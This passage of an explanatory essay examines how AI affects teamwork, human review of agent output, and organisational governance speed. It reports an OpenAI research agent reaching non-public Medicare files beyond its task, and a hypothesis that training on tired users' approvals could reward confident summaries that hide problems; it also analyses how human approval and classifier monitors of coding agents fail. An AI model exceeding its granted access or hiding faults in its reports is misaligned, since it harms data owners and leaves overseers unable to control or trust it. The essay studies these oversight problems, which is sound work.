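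A company that uses AI to produce ideas may still want people to argue over which one to pursue. At Procter & Gamble, pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas, as rated by experts, about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random guess. The gap between the best and worst idea in a set was about the same in every condition, so participants with AI did not face an obviously harder choice. They still ended up with better proposals because all their ideas were better.

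Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poorer choices. Chatbots tend to approve of whatever their users propose, while a colleague may object. People may also understand an idea less deeply if they did not work it out themselves. The experiment tested neither explanation.

The second reason raises the question of who owns the result. When two colleagues write a proposal, each can usually identify her own parts and answer for them. If an AI wrote most of the sentences, the employee who submits them is responsible for reasoning she may never have gone through. Neither experiment measured whether people felt that the work was theirs. Participants with AI at Procter & Gamble were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top tenth, although their proposals were better than those of people working alone without it. They may have felt unsure of work they had not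 written, or they may have assumed that all their competitors had AI too, since the researchers had not told them that the conditions differed.

People enjoyed working with the AI. Their enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more than those of people working alone without it, by 0.46 standard deviations if they worked alone and 0.64 if they worked in pairs. For pairs without AI, the difference was 0.27. Participants reported these feelings on a single day, and the tool was new to some of them, so the results don't show whether an employee would still feel this way after a year with an AI and no colleague.

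### More alike

Text produced with AI is also more uniform. Ju and Aral used a model to convert each advertisement's text into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each advertisement was from the average for its type of team. The distance was roughly 0.30 for human pairs and 0.09 lower, or nearly a third, for people with an AI partner. People who left more of the text to the AI produced advertisements closer to the average.

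Proposals written with AI at Procter & Gamble were also more alike than those written without it. The journal paper mentions this only in an endnote, while its main text stresses that AI did not narrow the range of quality. Both can be true, because ten proposals for much the same product can range from excellent to poor.

Similarity between ideas hardly matters to a single employee, but it can cancel out the gain in quality for a company that collects many ideas and needs one to succeed. Suppose ten employees each have a 10% chance of finding a winning idea, and their ideas are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If AI raises each employee's chance to 15%, but the ten proposals amount to only three different ideas, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. These figures are invented, and neither experiment measured how many different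 ideas a company would end up with. But the example shows why an evaluation that scores proposals one at a time can miss this loss.

### Joining a team that already works

The people in both experiments had mostly never worked together before, so they had no shared habits for the AI to disrupt. In an established team, a clerk may habitually sort files in the order her colleague needs, without the two ever having discussed it. If a faster AI takes over the sorting and uses another order, the colleague has to search for files, and the office may handle fewer of them than before.

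*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) found a loss of this kind in a laboratory experiment. The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that the teams performed worse even though the AI was better than people at the task itself, and attributes this to lower trust and failures of coordination. Poor coordination probably does more harm in a fast video game, which depends on timing, than in writing a proposal, where Procter & Gamble's staff could read the AI's answer whenever it suited them. The result is most relevant to office work in which an AI agent acts at the same time as others, such as running a warehouse or handling an outage.

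Current agents are far more capable than GPT-4o, but being good at a task doesn't necessarily make them good at cooperating. In *CooperBench* (2026), AI agents that had to cooperate with one another did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. The paper argues that cooperating with people takes the same skills, such as communicating intentions and understanding what others are trying to do. No people took part, so this is still a theory, and newer agents may cooperate better than those available in January 2026.

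Few experiments have put people and recent AI agents on the same team, and most of the evidence covers very short periods. Ju and Aral's participants worked with their partner for 40 minutes, and those at Procter & Gamble for a day. *Out of sync* (2026) covers five weeks with an agentic AI teammate, which is closer to the time a team needs to form habits.

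## What happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it?

An agent can draft a report or change a program in minutes, and an office that wants more output can start a second agent. The person who checks the results reads no faster than before. If she has to approve everything before it goes out, the office can deliver only as much as she can check, and a faster agent just adds to the work waiting for her review.

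### The reviewer's queue

Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs 24 minutes per item, so she can handle 20 items a day. Items arrive at random and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even when she has time to spare on average. In the simplest model of such a queue,

average days from arrival to approval = 1 / (items she can handle a day − items that arrive a day)

| Arrivals a day | Average time to approval | Average number of items on her desk |
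|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 day | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 day | 9 |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 10 to 19 a day, the delay becomes ten times as long, although the reviewer can still keep up. At 40 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by a full day's work every day.

Suppose a reviewer's workload doubles from 20 items a day to 40, which leaves her only 12 minutes for each. If 5% of items are wrong and the rush raises the share of errors she misses from 20% to 40%, the errors she lets through rise from 0.2 a day (20% of 1) to 0.8 (40% of 2). Twice the output therefore brings four times as many missed errors. She also catches more errors than before, 1.2 a day instead of 0.8, so a manager who counts only her catches will think review has improved. At this pace, missed errors would return to 0.2 a day only if the AI were wrong on 1.25%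 of items instead of 5%.

The office could instead hire reviewers, have software check items first, let some through unread or slow the agents down.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it into the product. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

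AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Reviewers had to deal with all the extra changes, whether or not AI caused them.

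The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the reported shares gives approximate numbers for each kind of review:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
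| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed (alone or as well as a person) | 19 | 260 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, with the median staying at around three a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer, and about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had read the code carefully. Some may have read it and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious faults.

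Changes that people did comment on also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first edit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more changes skipped the slow queue, not because reviewers cleared it.

It is less clear whether AI-written changes take more work to review than similar ones written by people. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents'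 pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, though pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that people give agents narrower tasks, which would make the changes quicker to approve.

Many open-source projects have little recorded review of AI work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in popular projects, but warns that maintainers may look at a change without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes people made with AI were approved faster when they came from contributors with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. Without AI, core members' changes were approved faster.

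*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with such traces was typically 8 points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% among projects active throughout. The starting rate of 50% was already well below average, so these contributors worked with less review even before they had agents.

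### What a stable revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review declined. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if many changes had immediately broken the product, developers would have had to revert them.

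A stable revert rate is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. If the number of changes triples at the same rate, so does the number of reverts, and customers notice the number of failures rather than the rate. Reverts also include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and a security hole or a tangled design may cause no trouble for a year. In the queue example, the share of all items that are wrong and get through rises from 1% to 2%. If one in ten of those leads to a revert, the revert rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among reverts made for other reasons.

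Developers might also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, so He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were therefore busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs. The test would miss faults that a colleague fixed or that took more than two weeks to appear.

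The share of pull requests that the company merged is an even weaker measure of quality, because lenient review raises it. This share fell gradually from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call the decline slight, but it means that the share of proposed changes that never entered the product rose from 9% to 15%.

### More code, few more releases

If checking limits what an organisation can deliver, output should rise most at the stage where AI does the work and less at each later stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

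| Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%.

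Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak link, a stage that limits the whole chain because the other stages can't replace it. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can take the place of another. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They estimate 0.25 between AI output and human effort. As an illustration, give the two equal weight in a single stage and set both to 1 at the start:

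output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is the most that any amount of AI work can add unless people also do more. The equal weights are invented, but any weights that count the human contribution put a limit on what more AI work alone can add.

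The pattern fits a shortage of human attention, but it has other possible causes. AI may write longer code for the same function, so 17 times as many lines may not mean 17 times as much software. Developers may put more changes into each release, or start projects they never meant to publish. Lack of demand may also matter, and hiring more reviewers would not fix that. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The developers also chose to adopt the tools, and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Stronger evidence that review is the bottleneck comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where the queue itself is visible.

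### Time saved and time spent

A developer who uses AI has to read and correct its output, so a fair measure of speed covers the whole task. The research organisation METR (2026) measured this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). As Dubach notes, the 16 developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. A manager therefore can't rely on staff's own sense of speed to judge whether AI saves time.

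The slowdown found in METR's first trial has probably ended. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks AI probably saved more time than they show. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Some also did other work while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

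Time that an author saves can become work for a colleague. If a developer finishes an hour sooner but two reviewers each need 20 extra minutes, the firm saves only 20 minutes. Aruna Ranganathan and Xinqi Maggie Ye saw this happen during eight months at a technology company with 200 employees. Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that engineers spent more time correcting AI-generated code that colleagues had passed on to them. Nobody had to use AI, but many employees took on tasks they would otherwise have given to others. Some wrote code by hand while agents produced another version in the background. They sent prompts during lunch and meetings, and felt less rested after breaks.

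Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which faster work raises expectations of speed, so people use AI more and attempt more. Their account comes from a single company, and some of the pressure may have had other causes. Data from He and colleagues suggest that longer hours are a modest part of intensified work. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Pull requests per active day rose much more, from 1.4 to 2.5. People therefore produced most of the extra output, and did the checking that came with it, on days they already worked.

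### Supervising an agent as it works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, such as one that deletes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading, because approving nearly every request is right if nearly all the commands are safe.

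A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with automation complacency.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks risky actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including all but six of those the testers refused. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so human review would have added almost nothing. The test used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier or the testers would refuse a safe one. Anthropic also sells the product and used the result to justify asking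 users for approval less often. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, although they knew somebody was evaluating them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are easier to understand than technical commands. But users may reject a plan just because they want something different, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully.

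People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This could be neglect or a sensible change of method. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and one of them is harmful. A user who approves each step makes 99 pointless decisions, and by the time the harmful one arrives she may be clicking through like the testers. If she lets the agent run and intervenes when something looks wrong, she can save her attention for the few moments that need it. That works if she is watching, can see the problem in time and can undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted draft from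 a copy. She can't undo an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. People who had bad experiences with the agent also probably gave up before their 750th session. Some interruptions may only add a detail the user forgot to mention.

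Outcomes would be a better test of step-by-step approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. This is further reason to doubt step-by-step approval, but users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The comparison also doesn't cover people who watch an agent work and interrupt it. For now, letting an agent run is easiest to defend where its actions can be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which relies on them being more alert than its testers were.

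### Is the design at fault?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents' design weakens oversight, and that the agents' developers leave users to make up for it. A user has to pursue her own goal while she approves steps, checks results and tries to foresee side effects, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can read them. After many requests for approval she stops paying attention, and because she isn't doing the work herself, she loses track of it and is badly prepared when something goes wrong. The paper cites experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

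They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, so training could favour confident summaries that hide problems, which would make users even less attentive. This step is a hypothesis. The evidence for the earlier steps is stronger, but much of it comes from older automation and chatbots. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that research on oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI.

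One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Anthropic's usage data partly support the objection, since experienced users supervise agents differently, though not necessarily better.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but these also take attention, which the user lacks. That reply is convincing for logs but less so for a classifier, which works without her attention and did far better than the testers. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review. A classifier can detect a command that wipes a database, but it may lack the information that the user's figures should exclude last year's refunds.

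### Review in name only

A software company can decide to merge low-risk changes without anyone reading them. But when an office refuses a benefits or insurance claim, a rule often requires a person to make the decision. If there are too many cases for the staff to review, the office can still formally comply by having someone sign each one without considering it.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims for treatments Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and sped up payment for routine claims. It also said nobody went without care because of the system, since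 the review came after treatment.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Comparing two codes may need no medical judgement, in which case the doctor's signature adds nothing, but if it does, 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise that judgement. Sorting software leaves little explanation in the file, whereas a language model can attach a page of specific, well-written reasons to every denial. A patient or a court would then find it harder to tell that nobody had considered the case.

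An office can look for such reviews in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend more time on complex cases, and whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether anyone catches them. But they warn that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. For example, a clerk who knows the office expects five minutes per file can leave each one open for five minutes without reading it.

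## Can an organisation's governance keep up with decisions made at machine speed?

A clerk who reads every file carefully can still miss a fault that affects many of them, because each wrong ruling may look reasonable by itself. Someone has to notice the pattern, and someone with the authority has to stop the AI. An organisation's governance cycle is the time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. How much the AI does in that time depends on its decision tempo, the rate at which it makes decisions or takes actions.

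### From fault to fix

Suppose an update makes a benefits office's AI misread a rule and refuse valid claims. The office then has to go through five steps:

| Step | In the benefits office | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An analyst notices that refusals have risen | Nobody looks until the monthly report |
| Escalate | She tells someone who can act | Her manager has no power to stop the AI |
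| Decide | A manager or committee stops the AI, changes it or leaves it running | The committee next meets in three weeks |
| Carry out | Engineers switch the AI off and clerks take over | An outside supplier runs the system |
| Verify | Staff check new rulings and reopen the wrong ones | Nobody recorded which version made which ruling |

Many organisations go through these steps on a fixed schedule, though the intervals vary a good deal. A risk committee might meet once a month and a board once a quarter. Model validation, in which specialists who did not build a model test whether it still works, often happens once a year. Internal auditors may return to the same system only every three years. The next table compares an AI that makes 2,000 decisions a day with an office of people who make 100, and assumes that both work every day.

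| Check | Interval | AI's decisions in between | People's decisions in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads an inbox | 1 day | 2,000 | 100 |
| Risk committee | 30 days | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Board | 91 days | 182,000 | 9,100 |
| Model validation | 1 year | 730,000 | 36,500 |
| Internal audit | 3 years | 2.2 million | 110,000 |

On average, a fault that starts at a random moment continues for half the interval between meetings before the next one. Most organisations can act sooner if a problem is obvious, so the meeting schedule matters most for faults that nobody complains about.

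### Wrong decisions before a stop

A simple formula gives the number of wrong decisions an organisation is exposed to:

wrong decisions before a stop = decisions a day × share wrong × days to detect, decide and act

If the AI gets 3% of its 2,000 daily decisions wrong and the office takes 20 days to stop it, the AI makes 1,200 wrong decisions in that time (2,000 × 0.03 × 20).

| Who decides | Time to detect | Time to decide and act | Wrong decisions before a stop |
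|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2,000 a day | 10 days | 10 days | 1,200 |
| AI, 2,000 a day | 1 day | 10 days | 660 |
| AI, 2,000 a day | 10 days | 1 hour | about 600 |
| AI, 2,000 a day | 1 day | 1 hour | about 62 |
| People, 100 a day | 10 days | 10 days | 60 |

An hour is enough only if the office has authorised a duty manager in advance to switch the AI off without asking anyone. Shortening only detection or only the decision to stop the AI still leaves about half the wrong decisions. The office has to shorten both to reduce them to the number its human clerks would have made with the slow cycle.

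Speed doesn't make a larger share of the decisions wrong. In 20 days the AI also gets 38,800 decisions right, and the clerks would need 400 days to handle the same 40,000 cases. But if managers accepted a 20-day cycle because it limited the damage to about 60 people, they need a one-day cycle to keep that limit with an AI that works 20 times as fast.

The formula assumes a steady error rate and treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. It suits faults that repeat across many cases, but is little help in assessing a single disastrous action.

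### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, flooded the stock market with orders. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense, but the regulator's order gives an unusually exact timeline. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets.)

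From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, and in about 45 minutes the software made over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

In Knight's case, most of the delay came after detection. Senior staff saw unusually large positions at the market open but could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring tool lagged, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Knight had no procedure for halting the software and stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause.

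Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The positions came to about $6.65 billion and, at an even pace, would have passed the limit within a second. A person cannot enforce a limit that fast, but software can. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

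The rules also required Knight's chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year, and the SEC found the 2012 certificate defective. A proper review might have revealed the missing controls before the trades, but a yearly certificate could not have interrupted them. Enforcement took over 14 months. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under that rule.

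### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later released. Dates are in Australian Eastern time.

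| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The agency, Services Australia, therefore accounts for less than 6 of the 89 days. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip inbox, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (The 84 days run from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email; in a single time zone, the gap was 83 days.) Checking the inbox every hour would have saved about a day and a half, while earlier discovery and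 prompt notice by OpenAI could have saved twelve weeks.

The prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident until 19 September, nine days after the email. The late notice made a bad impression, but it didn't delay the shutdown, because the agency's executives had the authority to take the portal offline and did so on 15 September. Two years earlier, auditors had rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents as only "partly effective", as GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports.

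The exposure formula fits this case poorly. The agent got into the portal in a single morning, so no committee could have stopped it in time. The delay still mattered because the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

In August, OpenAI found the access by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this allowed OpenAI to report another improper access, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. The claim comes from the company, and it isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the access or with its discovery. If they began with the access, the time to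 notify fell from 83 days to two.

### Limits that act without a meeting

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges first adopted such rules after the crash of 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Regulators and exchanges debate the thresholds beforehand, at their usual pace, so they don't have to meet to decide on a halt while prices are falling.

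Evidence on whether circuit breakers calm markets is mixed. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. But this is one episode, and prices might have recovered anyway. The 7% rule halted American trading four times in March 2020, and on two of those days prices ended well below the level at which trading had stopped. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 and dropped it after it closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. One explanation is that traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a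 mathematical model to show how this can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

These results matter less to a benefits office that wants to stop a faulty AI, because switching the AI off is certain to end its decisions, while a market circuit breaker has to change the behaviour of thousands of worried traders. The office's uncertainty is about when to switch it off. Anyone can measure market prices at once, but nobody knows on the day how many benefit rulings are wrong.

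The office has to choose something it can count, such as daily refusals. Suppose the AI normally refuses 20% of claims, or 400 a day, and the fault adds 60 wrongful refusals. Random variation would usually move the daily count by no more than about 36. An alarm set at 450 refusals would catch the fault on about 70% of days and give a false alarm about once a year. In an office that decides 100 claims a day, the same fault would raise refusals from 20 to 23, too small a change to distinguish from normal variation. Deciding more claims each day therefore makes some faults easier to detect, provided someone is counting. In practice, refusals also vary with the season and the mix of claims, so false alarms would be more frequent. The count would also miss a fault that made the AI wrongly grant as many claims as it wrongly refused, because the total number of refusals would not change.

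An automated system can also check individual actions against rules before the AI takes them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a test of such a system in a supply-chain workflow. Each check took 0.65 seconds on average, or about 22 minutes a day for 2,000 decisions. The system referred no cases to people needlessly, but it may have missed some that it should have referred. In two cases it found the right rules but drew the wrong conclusion.

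Whatever triggers the stop, someone has to accept beforehand the disruption a false alarm would cause, or staff will hesitate to let the stop take effect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* asks boards to increase their tolerance for brief outages of internet services and to name an executive who is accountable for AI risks. Its advice concerns security repairs, but a benefits office could likewise decide in advance how long it can leave claims waiting.

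### How much of this has anyone measured?

Few studies directly examine the mismatch between the speed of decisions and the speed of governance. The Knight and Medicare cases are well documented because they went badly. Regulators seldom have reason to write about a firm that stops a fault within a minute. The two cases therefore show where delays can occur, but not how long a typical organisation takes to stop a fault.

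Most recent papers argue from general principles. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that people cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act within 27 seconds, the time one attacker took to move from one computer to another inside a network. This is convincing for cyber attacks and trading, but not for every automated decision. For example, an AI that makes 2,000 decisions a day makes one every 43 seconds, so a manager who needs an hour to stop it allows only two or three more wrong decisions.

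The same paper cites a survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in how they govern their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. The two percentages measure different things and cannot be compared directly, but an organisation is unlikely to detect a fault in an agent that nobody monitors. Another survey found that 42% of organisations give authority over AI governance to a single role. The paper adds that the person in that role often cannot halt a deployment, which would leave nobody able to act on a reported problem.

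*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) uses "speed asymmetry" to describe a related problem in which public bodies adopt AI faster than they reform their institutions. The comparison is between months of adoption and years of reform, so an agency could have this problem even if its AI decided only ten cases a day. The paper offers a typology but does not measure delay.

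*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that extra layers of procedure make organisations slower to intervene, because more people have a role in oversight and fewer have clear power to decide. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a proposition to test. Knight is a partial counterexample, since it lacked written procedures for installing code on this system and for responding to incidents. More procedure would have helped there if it had specified who should disconnect and when. The number of rules probably matters less than whether one of them gives somebody on duty the power to stop the system.

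Organisations could get better evidence from drills in which they plant a harmless fault in a test copy of a system and time each step until someone stops it. Comparing the results from organisations with and without authority granted in advance would then show how much time that authority saves.

### A human overseer by law

Legislators have often responded to automated decisions by requiring that a person oversee them. *Article 14* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems were due to come under it on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed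 the date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. An AI that makes 2,000 decisions a day will make nearly a million during the 16-month delay.

Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Such a rule would achieve little, because one reviewer working eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each of 2,000 decisions. A good overseer could shorten both the detection and decision times in the exposure formula, but Article 14 sets no time limit for detecting a fault or acting on it.

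In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm it does. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

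Much of the evidence supports Green's first claim: the trained physicians followed planted errors, and the testers approved dangerous commands. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim in the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* that there is no evidence such oversight works. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who had information of their own, followed faulty scores less often than correct ones. Green's claim holds best for overseers who have no such information.

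Defenders of Article 14 can also reply that it requires effective oversight, so a system that people cannot correct would break the law rather than gain legitimacy from it. This reply depends on whether anyone can enforce the requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can use the manual to warn clerks about over-reliance, but the office decides whether each clerk gets 40 or 400 files a day.

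Green's proposal keeps the overseer, so it avoids the further objection that a claimant would have nobody to appeal to. It changes who has to prove that oversight works, and requires the proof before the system goes into use. Spatola (2026) makes a compatible proposal in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", and wants agencies to test whether reviewers still detect failures after long exposure to a system and under time pressure. An agency could meet the letter of Article 14 and also run this test. If the reviewers failed it, Green's rule would keep the system out of use, but an agency relying on the formal presence of an overseer might go ahead.

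### What slow governance is good for

Some delays exist for good reasons, although the discussion so far has treated every day of delay as a drawback. In three weeks, a committee can ask claimants' groups how a change would affect them, hear from the clerks who would carry it out, and find out whether the supposed fault was a correct reading of a new law. Services Australia spent a day or so confirming that OpenAI's warning was real, which made sense because the inbox also received hoaxes.

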